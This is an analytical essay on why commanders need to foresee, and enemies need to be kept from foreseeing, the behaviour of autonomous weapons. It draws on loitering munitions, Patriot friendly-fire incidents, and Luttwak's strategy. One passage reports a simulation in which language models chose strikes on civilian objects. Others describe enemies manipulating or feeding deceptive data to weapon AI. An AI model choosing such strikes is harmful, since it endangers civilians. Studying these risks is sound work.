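# Predictable to One's Own Commanders, Unpredictable to the Enemy: A Tension in Military AI

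## What predictability means for a weapon that chooses its own actions

Armed forces want their own commanders, but not the enemy, to be able to foresee what a weapon that chooses its own actions will do. This matters most for autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without further human action once someone has activated them. That definition follows a 2012 Pentagon directive, which Altmann and Sauer quote in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*. Whether a military can be predictable to its commanders and unpredictable to the enemy depends first on what it means to predict such a weapon, and people use the word for several different abilities.

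A loitering munition is a small unmanned aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until its sensors detect something to attack. Some types, such as Israel's Harpy, attack radars. Suppose a crew launches one toward a stretch of coast where it believes the enemy has air-defense radars. The munition flies a search pattern, scans for radar signals and dives on the first that matches its stored list of enemy types. The crew can accept not knowing which radar the munition will strike, when it will strike, or whether it will find one. But the crew does need to know that the munition will stay inside the search area, ignore the weather radar at the civilian airport and the radar of a friendly ship offshore, and come down somewhere harmless if it finds nothing.

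The enemy's radar operators want to know when the munition will be overhead, which signals trigger its dive, and above all whether switching off their radar for ten minutes will save them.

### Four things one might forecast

These questions sort into four kinds, and the two crews care about them unequally.

| Object of the forecast | The launching crew asks | The radar crew asks |
|---|---|---|
| The next action | Will it turn north now? (This rarely matters.) | When will it dive, and from which side? |
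| The range of possible actions | Can it leave the search area, or attack anything other than a radar? | Can it attack a radar that has gone silent? |
| The result | Will it knock out an enemy radar by morning and hit nothing else? | Will our radar survive the night? |
| The conditions of failure | Which signals, weather or jamming would make it miss or hit the wrong thing? | Which of those conditions can we create? |

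A crew may be able to answer one of these questions but not the others. If the munition flies a fixed pattern of parallel lines, its crew can state every turn in advance and still not know whether the flight will end in a hit, since that depends on whether an enemy operator switches on a radar as the munition passes.

In the opposite case, people can predict the outcome but not the actions that lead to it. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes such a case in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), using the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Yudkowsky cannot predict Kasparov's moves or tell them from a lesser grandmaster's, because for either player he can only look for the move that seems best to him. His belief that Kasparov is the stronger player is still testable. He expects the final position to be a win for Kasparov, and the stronger his belief, the more probability he puts on a win rather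 than a draw or loss. Similarly, programmers who could predict all of their chess program's moves would play as well as the program does. They can't, but they would still bet heavily on its beating an amateur.

Yudkowsky's other example of such a forecast is a friend driving him to the airport through a city he does not know. He cannot predict the individual turns, but he is confident that the car will arrive. His confidence depends on believing that the friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan well enough to get there, and knows the city. For the munition, the equivalents are the goal its designers built into it, how well its sensors and steering work, and how well its design fits the place where it flies. If any of these is missing, the forecaster can no longer predict the result, and cannot predict the individual steps either.

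The pattern does not require much intelligence either. A person who sets a thermostat to 20 degrees can forecast the room's temperature all winter but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather. Any process that keeps correcting itself toward a target behaves this way.

In one respect, the chess case makes weapons look more predictable than they are. The forecast "Kasparov wins" covers many different games, including ones in which he gives up his queen, and a spectator who has bet on him does not mind which he plays. A commander minds a great deal what the munition hits on the way to success, so he needs a much narrower forecast than "an enemy radar is out of action". Knowing the weapon's goal supports the narrower forecast only so far as the goal includes the things he wants spared. If the munition's programming contains nothing about the airport, its skill at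 finding radars does not reassure him about the airport and may give him cause for concern.

The range of actions a weapon could take often matters more to the crew launching it than which action it takes next. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues point out in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the unpredictability of such a weapon always has bounds, because its hardware and software limit what it can do. A munition with fuel for two hours cannot attack a city five hours away, whatever its software computes. A speaker for Article 36, a British group that campaigns for limits on weapons, similarly says that a commander needs to know what will fall within the weapon's target profile (the pattern of sensor readings that triggers an attack), including objects that nobody means to hit. The speaker adds that this does not require every commander to be a programmer.

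The International Committee of the Red Cross also focuses on consequences. Blanchard and colleagues quote its 2021 call for a ban on autonomous weapons whose *effects* people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A weapon could satisfy that wording even if people could not predict its individual maneuvers. Blanchard and colleagues reply that predictability runs along a spectrum with no obvious place to draw the line. They also think the line should depend on the stakes, so a very unpredictable system that can do almost no harm may be acceptable.

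Predictability also depends on knowing the conditions under which a weapon fails. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, written at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, considers this knowledge part of controlling an autonomous system. This knowledge is often the hardest to get. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* gives two examples. If testing has shown that a targeting camera sometimes mistakes trees for civilians, soldiers can watch for that error and plan around it. If an infrared sensor mistakes a cluster of hot radiators for a group of people, and no test included radiators, soldiers have no reason to suspect an error until the shooting is over.

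Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), thinks this second kind of failure is built into the technology. In UNIDIR's announcement of his report on data problems in military systems, he calls the failure modes of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". Predicting that a system will sometimes fail is still a forecast, though not a detailed one, even if "unforeseeable", taken literally, would make the fourth kind of forecast impossible. In *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021) describe the problem this creates for responsibility. It may be impossible to hold anyone responsible for a failure that nobody could specifically anticipate, yet the fact that all such systems fail may be reason enough to anticipate harm.

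### Predictable to whom

A weapon can be predictable to one side and unpredictable to the other because predictability depends partly on who is predicting. Spazian and colleagues report UNIDIR's finding that predictability and understandability are not static or universally measurable, and that how far operators can anticipate a system depends on, among other things, the surroundings in which it works and their own capacity to understand it. Yudkowsky's trouble predicting Kasparov's moves comes partly from his own limits as a player, since a rival champion would guess more of them.

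Let P(X | K) be the probability that an observer who knows K assigns to an event X. Suppose that the munition can approach from any of eight directions and that its crew has loaded the order in which it will use them. For the event "the next pass comes from the north-east", the crew's probability is 1 or 0, and it is right. The radar operators know only that there are eight directions, so they can do no better than 1/8. The two probabilities differ only because the crew and the operators have different knowledge K.

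If X is "it will attack a radar somewhere in this area tonight", the two sides may give it nearly the same probability, since both can see what the weapon is for. A military that wants the weapon to be predictable to its own side but not to the enemy therefore has two options. It can give its own people information that the enemy lacks about the same event. Or it can settle for predicting different events from those the enemy needs to predict. The crew then foresees the limits on the weapon's actions and the result, but the radar operators don't learn the minute and direction of the attack in time.

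The enemy can sometimes predict a weapon's behavior better than its owner can. The crew knows the munition's software, but the enemy's radar operators know where the real radars and the decoys are and when they intend to switch them on. Because the munition responds to those signals, the operators can foresee some things about its flight better than the crew can. There are also things that neither side can foresee. Spazian and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty of prediction to the weapons themselves and part to the complex, changing nature of conflict, which an owner cannot change by keeping better secrets. Unpredictability that affects both sides does hide the weapon's behavior from the enemy, but it also hides it from the weapon's own side.

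### Reliability and understandability

Wallach (2016), in *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, notes that reliability and similar terms have traditionally been the standard for judging mechanical systems and weaponry. Reliability differs from predictability. In *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues*, Doyle, Tucci and colleagues (2022) polled experts on trust in autonomous systems, then compiled definitions from the literature. They define reliability as the extent to which a system does or does not fail, and observe that a failure may be quite predictable.

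Suppose one munition hits an enemy radar in 70 of 100 launches and misses only when the radar goes silent, while another hits in 95 and nobody knows what sets the five misses apart. The second is more reliable, but the first fails more predictably. A crew worried about a friendly ship offshore might sensibly prefer the first, because it knows that a miss means only a lost munition. But once enemy operators discover that going silent defeats this munition, they can do it whenever they like. Scharre lists "enemy behavioral manipulation" among the risks of autonomous weapons, separately from hacking, and this tactic would be a mild case of it.

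Even reliability is less absolute than a single percentage makes it look. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* suggests asking whether a system is reliable for a given task in the hands of a given user, rather than whether it is reliable in general. A munition with an excellent record over open sea may have a poor one near a busy port, and a trained crew will know to keep it away from there.

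Understandability concerns the reasons for a system's behavior. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, combines it with predictability in the requirement that AI do what people expect of it, and for intelligible reasons. A system can meet either part of this requirement without the other. A rule such as "fly toward the strongest enemy signal" is easy to understand, but the crew still can't say where the munition will go, because the enemy controls the signals. Conversely, a crew that has watched a system behave the same way in ten thousand trials might confidently forecast the next one without knowing why the system works. That confidence is useful, but it isn't justified in conditions the trials left out, where understanding the reasons would have helped.

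Lawyers have not settled how much the reasons for a weapon's choices matter. A post for the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) lists ten questions, the first of which is whether an AI process can count as discriminating between lawful and unlawful targets if nobody can explain its outcome.

*Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) defines predictability by how far one can answer the question "what will an AI system do?", and its "predictability problem" covers correct outcomes as well as incorrect ones. If a munition turns away from a radar, drops behind a ridge and returns from the side that the radar's operators are not watching, it has done its job very well. But its own crew may have been as surprised as the enemy. If they had planned for a friendly helicopter to use the space behind that ridge, the maneuver could have endangered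 the helicopter.

### Who can intervene, and where the behavior comes from

How much an operator needs to forecast depends on how often he gets to look. Scharre distinguishes three types of control:

- *In the loop* (semi-autonomous operation): the machine performs a task, then stops and waits for a person's approval. The munition finds a radar, sends its reading to the crew and holds off until someone agrees.
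- *On the loop* (supervised autonomous operation): the machine carries on unless a person steps in. The munition reports that it is about to dive, and the crew may call it off.
- *Out of the loop* (fully autonomous operation): nobody can supervise the machine and intervene in time. Scharre's everyday example is a thermostat in an empty house, whose owner learns how it performed on coming home.

With a person in the loop, a bad forecast about target selection does little harm, because the crew sees the choice before it takes effect. If no one is in the loop, the crew must forecast the weapon's behavior for the whole flight before launch. These categories describe the human's role, not the machine's intelligence. Spazian and colleagues define autonomy as a system's latitude in how it pursues its goals, and intelligence as its ability to work out the best way to reach them. A crude radar-seeking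 weapon beyond radio range has plenty of autonomy but hardly any intelligence, and its crew may be able to predict its behavior rather well.

The machine's behavior comes from its policy, the rule that turns what it senses into what it does. Programmers can write the policy by hand, for example, "if the signal matches type A and lies inside the boundary, dive." A training process can also produce it by adjusting a large set of numbers until the system performs well on examples or in simulated flights. People can read a handwritten policy, although they may miss interactions in a long one. Reading the numbers in a learned policy reveals little, so its owners have to rely mostly on testing, and a test covers only the conditions that someone thought to include. Doyle and colleagues describe the usual failure, dataset shift, in which the data the system receives in use differ from the data it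 learned from, perhaps only because the sensor has a different resolution.

Testing can still yield statistical forecasts. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) proposes a field of study around anticipating indicators such as a system's performance and safety, which describe its overall conduct. In a military example, *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises in which language models, systems trained to produce text, made the targeting choices. These were off-the-shelf models of the kind that armed forces are considering as planning aids, and they controlled no weapons. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per simulation and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. From these rates, a reader could tell which model was likelier to propose striking civilian objects, but not what either would do on a given turn. The rates are therefore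 much more useful to a ministry choosing between products than to an officer judging a single recommendation. Drinkall also cautions that the exercise does not predict how versions adapted for military use would behave.

All this assumes that the policy does not change after testing. In most of the cases so far, the munition reacts to its surroundings by a fixed policy, but some systems could go on learning after deployment, which would change the policy itself. Under Blanchard and colleagues' definition, an autonomous weapon can at least change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal, as the munition does when it passes from searching to diving, and it may also be able to change the rules that govern those transitions. In their view, learning from past encounters or present battlefield conditions is a way to improve a weapon's performance, but it also makes the weapon less predictable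 overall.

When a munition learns in the field, its crew's forecasts become less reliable because they rest on tests of a policy the munition may no longer have. Drinkall raises a related legal problem. States have a duty to review new weapons before using them, but a review in advance assumes that further training won't alter the system. The enemy's forecasts also become less reliable, because whatever its engineers worked out from last month's wreckage describes last month's policy. Which side loses more predictive ability depends on whether the crew can inspect and retest the changed munition before it flies again. A crew that recovers its aircraft may be able to do this, but a crew whose aircraft learns in mid-flight cannot.

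## Why commanders need to foresee what their own weapons will do

Once a crew has launched a munition that it cannot reach by radio, it can control the weapon only through its earlier decisions about where and when to send it and with which settings. Scharre starts his account of control from this situation. He argues that control over an unsupervised system has two parts. The operator must be able to predict how the system will behave where he uses it, including when it will fail, so that he can keep it out of situations it cannot handle. The operator must also be able to correct the system when it does something he did not intend.

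Scharre counts any departure from the operator's intention as a failure, even if nothing has broken. The weapon failure that worries him most is what the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy calls an unintended engagement, in which force harms people or damages objects that the operators did not mean to target.

### How much harm a weapon can do before anyone stops it

Scharre uses the term *damage potential* for the harm a failing system could do before a person corrects it. It depends partly on the inherent hazard of the task, which varies with the warhead, the targets and the surroundings. For example, a weapon that targets people endangers civilians more than one that targets radars. Damage potential also depends on how long the correction takes, how fast the weapon fires, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel.

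To show how much these factors matter, he compares four weapons that could all use the same radar-seeking sensor and software. Suppose the software begins to mistake friendly or civilian radars for enemy ones.

- The HARM is an American missile that a pilot fires at a radar whose position he knows or suspects. It flies for about four and a half minutes and can search only a small area, so a wrong radar would have to be in that area during those minutes. If one missile goes astray, the pilot can stop firing.
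- The Harpy loitering munition stays up for more than two and a half hours and searches a wide area, which gives it many more chances to come across a wrong radar. It can destroy only one, but its crew may be unable to recall others already in the air.
- A hypothetical drone that asked its controllers to approve each target could also search a wide area. If it began proposing friendly radars, the controllers could refuse, or stop approving after one mistake.
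- The same drone without the approval step might stay up for 8 to 24 hours and go on attacking until it had no missiles left.

A rough formula puts the factors together. Let h be the harm from one wrong attack, r the number of wrong attacks the weapon makes per hour once it has begun to fail, t the hours until someone corrects it, and m the number of missiles on board. Then

damage potential ≈ h × min(r × t, m)

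where a longer reach raises r, because a weapon that covers more ground meets more things it could mistake for a target. A drone with six missiles that attacks one wrong radar an hour will have destroyed six if its controllers need ten hours to notice, and one if they need an hour.

Identical weapons run identical software, so a flaw in one is probably a flaw in all of them. Scharre therefore wants militaries to add up the damage potential of every weapon of a type that is operating at the same time. If forty of these drones are out on the same night and the same conditions trigger the fault in each, the total is 240 radars instead of six. A pilot who fires HARMs one at a time can learn about a rare fault by seeing it happen once. The commander of the forty drones would see it only after most of the harm was done, so he needs to know about it before he launches them.

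### Why a more capable weapon is harder to foresee

A land mine's behavior is easy to predict because it can do so little. A weapon that works in more places or does a harder task has to take account of more things, which requires more parts and more code, interacting in more ways. Scharre gives the example of a car that drives itself through a crowded city. Nobody can say in advance exactly when it will have to stop or turn, and if somebody could, the car would not need to decide for itself. People delegate such tasks because they want the machine to handle situations they did not foresee, so they deliberately give up some ability to predict what it will do.

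Software errors can also make weapons less predictable to their own commanders. By the estimates Scharre cites, the software industry averages 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, and rigorous testing has in some cases cut this to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has over 20 million lines. Even at the lower rates, it would have 2,000 to 10,000 errors, and although most may never matter, nobody can say which ones will.

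Failures can also come from conditions that everyone knows about. When eight F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, all of their onboard computers shut down as they crossed the international date line. The engineers' tests had not shown how crossing it would affect the software. Patriot, the US Army's air-defense missile system, had a similar hidden problem in the 1991 Gulf War. In a 1992 report that the AI Incident Database reproduces in part, Congress's auditors traced a battery's failure to intercept a Scud missile at Dhahran to a tracking calculation that grew less accurate the longer the system ran.

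Because of cases like these, Scharre calls it a common misunderstanding to describe complex systems as "unpredictable". The F-22s might have flown for years over one side of the Pacific without a surprise, and the battery at Dhahran would have tracked targets well soon after someone switched it on. Operators may be able to predict such a system's behavior under most conditions, but they don't know the conditions under which it fails. A crew at Dhahran that had known about the timing error could have restarted the computer.

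A low average failure rate does not make up for a commander's inability to foresee what a weapon will do. Suppose tests show that a weapon attacks a friendly unit in 1 of every 10,000 encounters. Scharre suspects that policymakers would reasonably call this fairly safe. But in a campaign with a million such encounters, the weapon would attack friendly units about 100 times. Testers would need about 30,000 encounters in a row without an error to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, and their result would hold only if the tests resembled the war.

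Without that much evidence, people rely on judgment, which varies with their jobs. After the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA staff's estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher figures coming from engineers and the lower ones from managers.

Scharre uses the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of *normal accidents* to explain why careful organizations still suffer such failures. The theory concerns systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Faults in unrelated parts of a complex system can combine in ways that nobody has anticipated, and tight coupling means that one step leads to the next too quickly for people to work out what is happening and intervene.

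Perrow's main case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. A repair tag hid the light showing that a valve in the emergency cooling system was closed, and then a different valve stuck open. All this took 13 seconds, but the operators needed two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open valve. Such accidents may be rare, but Perrow thinks that a complex, tightly coupled system will have one if it runs long enough.

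Discipline may achieve more than the theory implies. The US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. It then set up a safety program, SUBSAFE, and by 2003 it had lost no submarine certified under that program. Scharre accepts this record, but he thinks it would be effectively impossible to hold every autonomous weapon in many countries' forces to the same standard. The US submarine service is small, and its Russian counterpart has had a far higher accident rate.

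### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two coalition aircraft and killed three airmen. A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and missile launchers. It fires only when a person approves in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it.

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March, a British Tornado returning from Iraq began its descent toward an air base in Kuwait. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot battery's computer classified the aircraft as a radar-homing (anti-radiation) missile heading straight for the battery. The battery sent a coded identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, but the Tornado did not reply because its IFF equipment had a fault, probably in the power supply, that its crew did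 not know about. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and it fired, as its rules of engagement allowed.

The inquiry named eight contributory factors, several of which concern how people expected the Patriot to behave. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered types from all over the world, far more than the known Iraqi threat, and were broad enough to fit a Tornado starting its descent. The crew had practiced on generic threats and had little training in spotting false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a neighboring battery. They also lacked one of the sets of IFF codes that coalition aircraft were using. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

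US Central Command's narrower investigation traced the misidentification to the failure of the aircraft's IFF transponder, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. His view fits the evidence better, because transponders do fail, and the battery's criteria and rules led it to fire on an aircraft whose transponder had failed.

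In the Tornado's case, the main failure of prediction was that the weapon's crew did not foresee that the software would label a friendly aircraft on its way to land as a missile. A person had to approve the launch, but MIT Technology Review reports that the control station presents the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen, and the Army had trained its crews to trust them. An operator who sees only those conclusions and trusts them adds little evidence of his own by approving. Anyone who counted on that approval as a safeguard had therefore misjudged the operators as well.

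After the Tornado's loss, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire until someone returned them to ready status. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) how this precaution contributed to the next loss. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, who only wanted to prepare, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries below him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Its missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet and killed the pilot, Nathan White.

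Investigators could not say why the missile hit the Hornet. Scharre mentions that the missile's own sensor may have found the nearby aircraft after launch. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, instead reported that the system had classified the aircraft itself as a ballistic missile.

On Hawley's account, the failure here was in predicting how people and the machine would interact. Automatic mode worked as its designers intended, and the tactical director's order would have been harmless in semi-automatic mode. The director either did not know or had forgotten which mode the batteries were in. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that the military investigation blamed operators at two Patriot batteries. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought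 that the board was judging with hindsight and that the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

Others had seen the danger. Hawley's early studies of Patriot suggested that automatic mode was unsuitable for use against aircraft, and the Army's first guidance told units not to use that mode. In the 1991 war Patriot engaged Scuds automatically, and the Army came to rely on automatic mode. Hawley warned against it in 1992 but, by his account, his warning had no effect. The Defense Science Board noted that the IFF system had performed badly in many training exercises, and Scharre adds that batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training. CBS-11 News (2004), whose reporter had accompanied a Patriot battery during the 2003 war, found evidence that friendly aircraft had appeared on Patriot radars as incoming missiles. The Army had much of the knowledge it needed to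 forecast these accidents, but it did not reach the people who had a minute to decide.

The Patriot's friendly-fire record looks better or worse depending on the denominator. Of the batteries' 11 engagements, nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two (18 percent) were against friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the batteries shot down a friendly aircraft about once per 20,000 sorties. The Board estimated that the 60 Patriot fire units in the theater (U.S. Army (2004) counts 54 batteries) had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft.

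A Patriot officer in Stars and Stripes' *Army stands behind Patriot missile system as critics question its value* defended the system by counting sorties, while Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, a Washington think tank, objected to his statistics and suspected a systemic problem. The chance that a Patriot would shoot down a pilot about to fly home was about 1 in 20,000, but a commander who hears that a battery is about to fire needs to know how likely the target is to be friendly, which was nearly 1 in 5. Two accidents are too few to fix either rate precisely, but the gap between them is real. Friendly sorties outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1, so even a very small error rate produced a noticeable share of wrong targets.

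If Iraq had fired 900 missiles into the same air traffic, and the batteries had engaged them all and made the same two errors, only about 1 target in 450 would have been friendly. The Board similarly says that the Patriot's largely automatic procedures, which heavy missile attacks would have required, were poorly suited to Iraq. A commander's forecast from one war can be badly wrong in another even if the weapon has not changed.

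### What else rests on the forecast

Friendly units have to predict a weapon's behavior as well as the commander who owns it does. The Tornado's crew followed the published speeds and heights for returning aircraft, but the planners had not accounted for the Patriot batteries' locations and range. The Board asked for safe return corridors. By Scharre's account, a Patriot radar locked onto a US Air Force F-16 a day after the Tornado was lost. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired on it, destroying its radar but killing nobody. He did not know what the radar would do next, and he had good reason not to wait.

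Commanders also need foresight to make the legal judgment required before an attack, which weighs the expected military advantage against the expected harm to civilians. A pilot who fires a HARM can consider whether a particular radar stands in a town, but the operator of a Harpy can only judge the military need and the likely harm for radars across the whole area. Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021), in *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, a study for the US Navy, add that a mission must not last so long or range so far that it invalidates the planning done before it. For example, a commander may judge an attack lawful because a road is empty at dusk, but that judgment no longer holds if the munition arrives during the morning traffic.

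A weapon can also attack a legitimate target when its commander wanted no attack at all. Scharre worries about this with recoverable drones, because a military might send them to patrol during a tense period before fighting begins.

Stumborg and colleagues want a person to be legally accountable for an autonomous system at all times, including when operations move fast. The dispute over the tactical director shows how difficult this is when that person misunderstands the system. The Army could hold the director responsible because he gave the order. But if he could not reasonably have been expected to foresee the launch, a reprimand punishes him for a problem that lay partly in the mode settings and the training.

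Finally, commanders may refuse to use a weapon whose behavior they cannot foresee. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, several of whom work in the Pentagon's AI office, warn in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) that commanders "may be unable or reluctant to trust" recommendations that nobody can explain. With the Patriot, the Army made errors of both too much and too little trust. After 1991 it trusted the automatic mode more than it should have. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders trusted the system less, but they left it switched on behind an improvised safeguard whose effects the tactical director misjudged. Better forecasts of the Patriot's behavior would have helped them decide how much to trust it.

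### The comparison with human soldiers

One objection is that commanders cannot foresee what their soldiers will do either. Soldiers misread maps, panic, disobey and sometimes murder prisoners. A human operator approved the shot at the Tornado, a human officer gave the order that killed the Hornet's pilot, and a human pilot attacked the Patriot battery. If armies can fight with soldiers this unpredictable, it seems unfair to demand more foresight with machines.

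One objection to requiring commanders to predict each action of a weapon is that no commander has ever been able to do this for a platoon. The objection succeeds against that requirement. The usual replies are that commanders have other grounds for relying on soldiers, namely shared training, common sense and the fact that different people make different mistakes.

Training helps officers predict what their subordinates will do. A captain who was once a lieutenant can ask himself what he would do in the lieutenant's place, and he will often be roughly right. He cannot do this with a neural network. Scharre describes an experiment in which networks that usually recognized objects about as well as people do were shown images that looked to people like static or wavy lines. The networks classified them as animals or other objects with more than 99.6 percent confidence. Scharre worries that an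 officer could not have guessed these errors by imagining himself in the machine's place, because they were so unlike human ones.

This reply still applies to current systems. Kapusta and colleagues (2025) warn that in modern machine-learning models, a small change to the input can produce a chaotic change in the output. But testers can run the same software through the same simulated ambush ten thousand times, which no army can do with a lieutenant. In familiar conditions, a machine with a fixed policy may well be easier to predict than the lieutenant. The captain's understanding of the lieutenant is more useful in conditions that nobody tested.

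Common sense makes soldiers useful when their orders don't fit the situation. In April 1999 the crew of an American F-15E was steering a bomb by its camera toward a suspected radar in Serbia. Seconds before impact, the picture cleared and showed what looked like a church steeple, so the weapons officer steered the bomb into an empty field. His commander had given no instruction about that church but could have expected an officer to spare it. A more extreme case is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a warning system reported five American missiles. The rules required him to report an attack, but he thought a first strike with only five missiles made no sense and reported a malfunction. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the false alarm.

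Petrov's superiors could not have predicted his action from their own rules. The common-sense reply therefore shows only that a commander can sometimes rely on the result because the soldier understands the purpose, even when the soldier's actions are unpredictable. Yudkowsky's friend on the way to the airport is a similar case. Soldiers sometimes fail to use this judgment, as the Patriot crew did when it fired on the Tornado.

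Recent AI weakens the common-sense reply more than the one about training. In 2016 Scharre wrote that autonomous systems cannot step outside their instructions. A present-day language model can often detect that the coordinates in a strike order belong to its own side's base if it has the base's location, though a radar-seeking munition has no such model. Scharre allowed that more general systems might one day weigh this kind of context, but he expected them to bring other, possibly more serious, problems. Kapusta and colleagues still call AI algorithms "surprisingly brittle" and warn that enemies may feed deceptive data to a military decision aid.

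Scharre argues that people in the same situation may reach quite different conclusions, so thousands of them are extremely unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way. Suppose each of 100 crews has a 1 percent chance of making a certain error on a given night. If their errors are independent, an average of one crew a night makes it, and the chance that ten or more do so on the same night is less than 1 in 10 million. Now suppose 100 identical weapons each have the same 1 percent chance of error, but a single condition, such as an unfamiliar radar signal, triggers the flaw in all of them. The average is still one error a night, but all 100 weapons make the error together on about one night in 100, and none make it on the other nights.

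Soldiers' mistakes are less independent than this calculation assumes. The Army had trained every Patriot crew to react quickly and trust the system, so a different crew might well have fired on the Tornado too. The same training that helps a captain predict his lieutenants also makes them likely to make the same mistakes. Copies of a program have this problem to a much greater degree than crews trained from the same manual, because the copies differ only in their inputs.

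This may be the strongest of the three replies for the systems of 2025 and 2026. Drinkall's simulations showed that language models differ in how readily they choose civilian targets, so a force that installed the same model in every headquarters would also spread that model's tendencies to all of them. Copying does let engineers correct a known flaw in every weapon at once, while retraining thousands of soldiers can take years. But the correction may introduce new flaws, which would also reach every weapon at once. Kapusta and colleagues therefore want AI systems retested whenever their developers update them.

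## What an enemy gains by predicting a machine

Armies were trying to be hard to predict long before they had computers, and surprise is one of the nine traditional "principles of war" in US doctrine. The U.S. Army's *FM 3-0 Operations* (2022) defines surprise as taking actions for which an enemy is unprepared. An attack the enemy expects can still surprise him if he learns the details too late to react effectively. By this definition, a loitering munition can surprise radar operators who have watched it circle for an hour, if they cannot tell when to switch their radar off.

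The manual's advice on achieving surprise is mostly to avoid regularity by varying tempo, timing, and the size and direction of attacks. For tactical deception, it recommends showing the enemy what he expects to see until the last possible moment and then doing something else. This works only if the enemy makes forecasts and trusts them, so a period of predictable behavior can be useful if the commander chooses when it ends.

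Simplicity is on the same list of nine principles. Simple plans reduce misunderstanding, and according to the manual, more complicated plans are more vulnerable to friction. An officer who varies everything to confuse the enemy may therefore also confuse the units beside him.

John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel whose briefings in the 1970s and 1980s influenced American ideas about maneuver, tried to confuse the enemy without confusing his own side. In *Patterns of Conflict* he described combat as a contest between two cycles of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The side that goes through its cycle faster and less regularly keeps surprising the other, whose commanders end up responding to situations that have already passed. Boyd hoped that confusion and then panic would follow. He wanted his own side to combine variety and speed with harmony, which would come from a common outlook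 built up in training. If a unit suddenly turns east, its neighbors can guess why because they know what it is trying to do, while the enemy sees the turn without knowing its purpose.

### The good road and the bad road

In *Strategy*, Edward Luttwak (2002) claims that a paradoxical logic pervades all of strategy, in which the enemy's expectations can reverse the value of a choice. His best-known example is a general choosing between two roads. As Reason's *The Paradoxes of War* retells it, one road is wide and well paved, and the other is rocky and narrow and will break vehicles, tire the troops and take longer. In peacetime anyone would take the good road, but a defender can also see which road is better and will block it. Hungarian Conservative quotes Luttwak's conclusion that in war "a bad road can be good precisely because it is bad".

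Some invented numbers show when this holds. Suppose that the good road costs the general 5 vehicles in breakdowns and the bad road 15, and that the defender can ambush only one of them, destroying 40 more. If p is the probability that the defender waits on the good road, the expected losses are

good road: 5 + 40p
bad road: 15 + 40(1 − p)

The bad road is the better choice once p exceeds 5/8. A general who thinks the defender is only guessing should take the good road, because the bad road has potholes. If he is sure the defender is waiting on the good road, he saves 30 vehicles by taking the bad one.

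Luttwak wrote about generals, but his example also applies to machines. A route planner that minimizes breakdowns and travel time without accounting for the defender's reasoning will choose the good road every time. The defender can work out the best route from the same map, without stealing the software, and set his ambush there. His forecast becomes more reliable as the planner gets better at finding the best route, because a poor planner would sometimes choose the bad road.

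Programmers can add the defender to the calculation, and the planner will then pick the bad road. But an enemy who knows about that change will guard the bad road instead. If the programmers repeat this kind of adjustment a fixed number of times, the planner still settles on one road, and an enemy who knows that number can work out which. One way to avoid this is a mixed strategy, in which the planner chooses at random with deliberately set probabilities.

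Luttwak's theory has its doubters. The foreword to a monograph from the Strategic Studies Institute, the US Army War College's research arm, raises the question of where the logic of policy fits in if war has a logic of its own. The two-road example leaves policy out. A government might want the good road because the bad one passes through a town full of refugees, and the enemy may be able to predict that preference too.

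### Turning a weapon's rule against it

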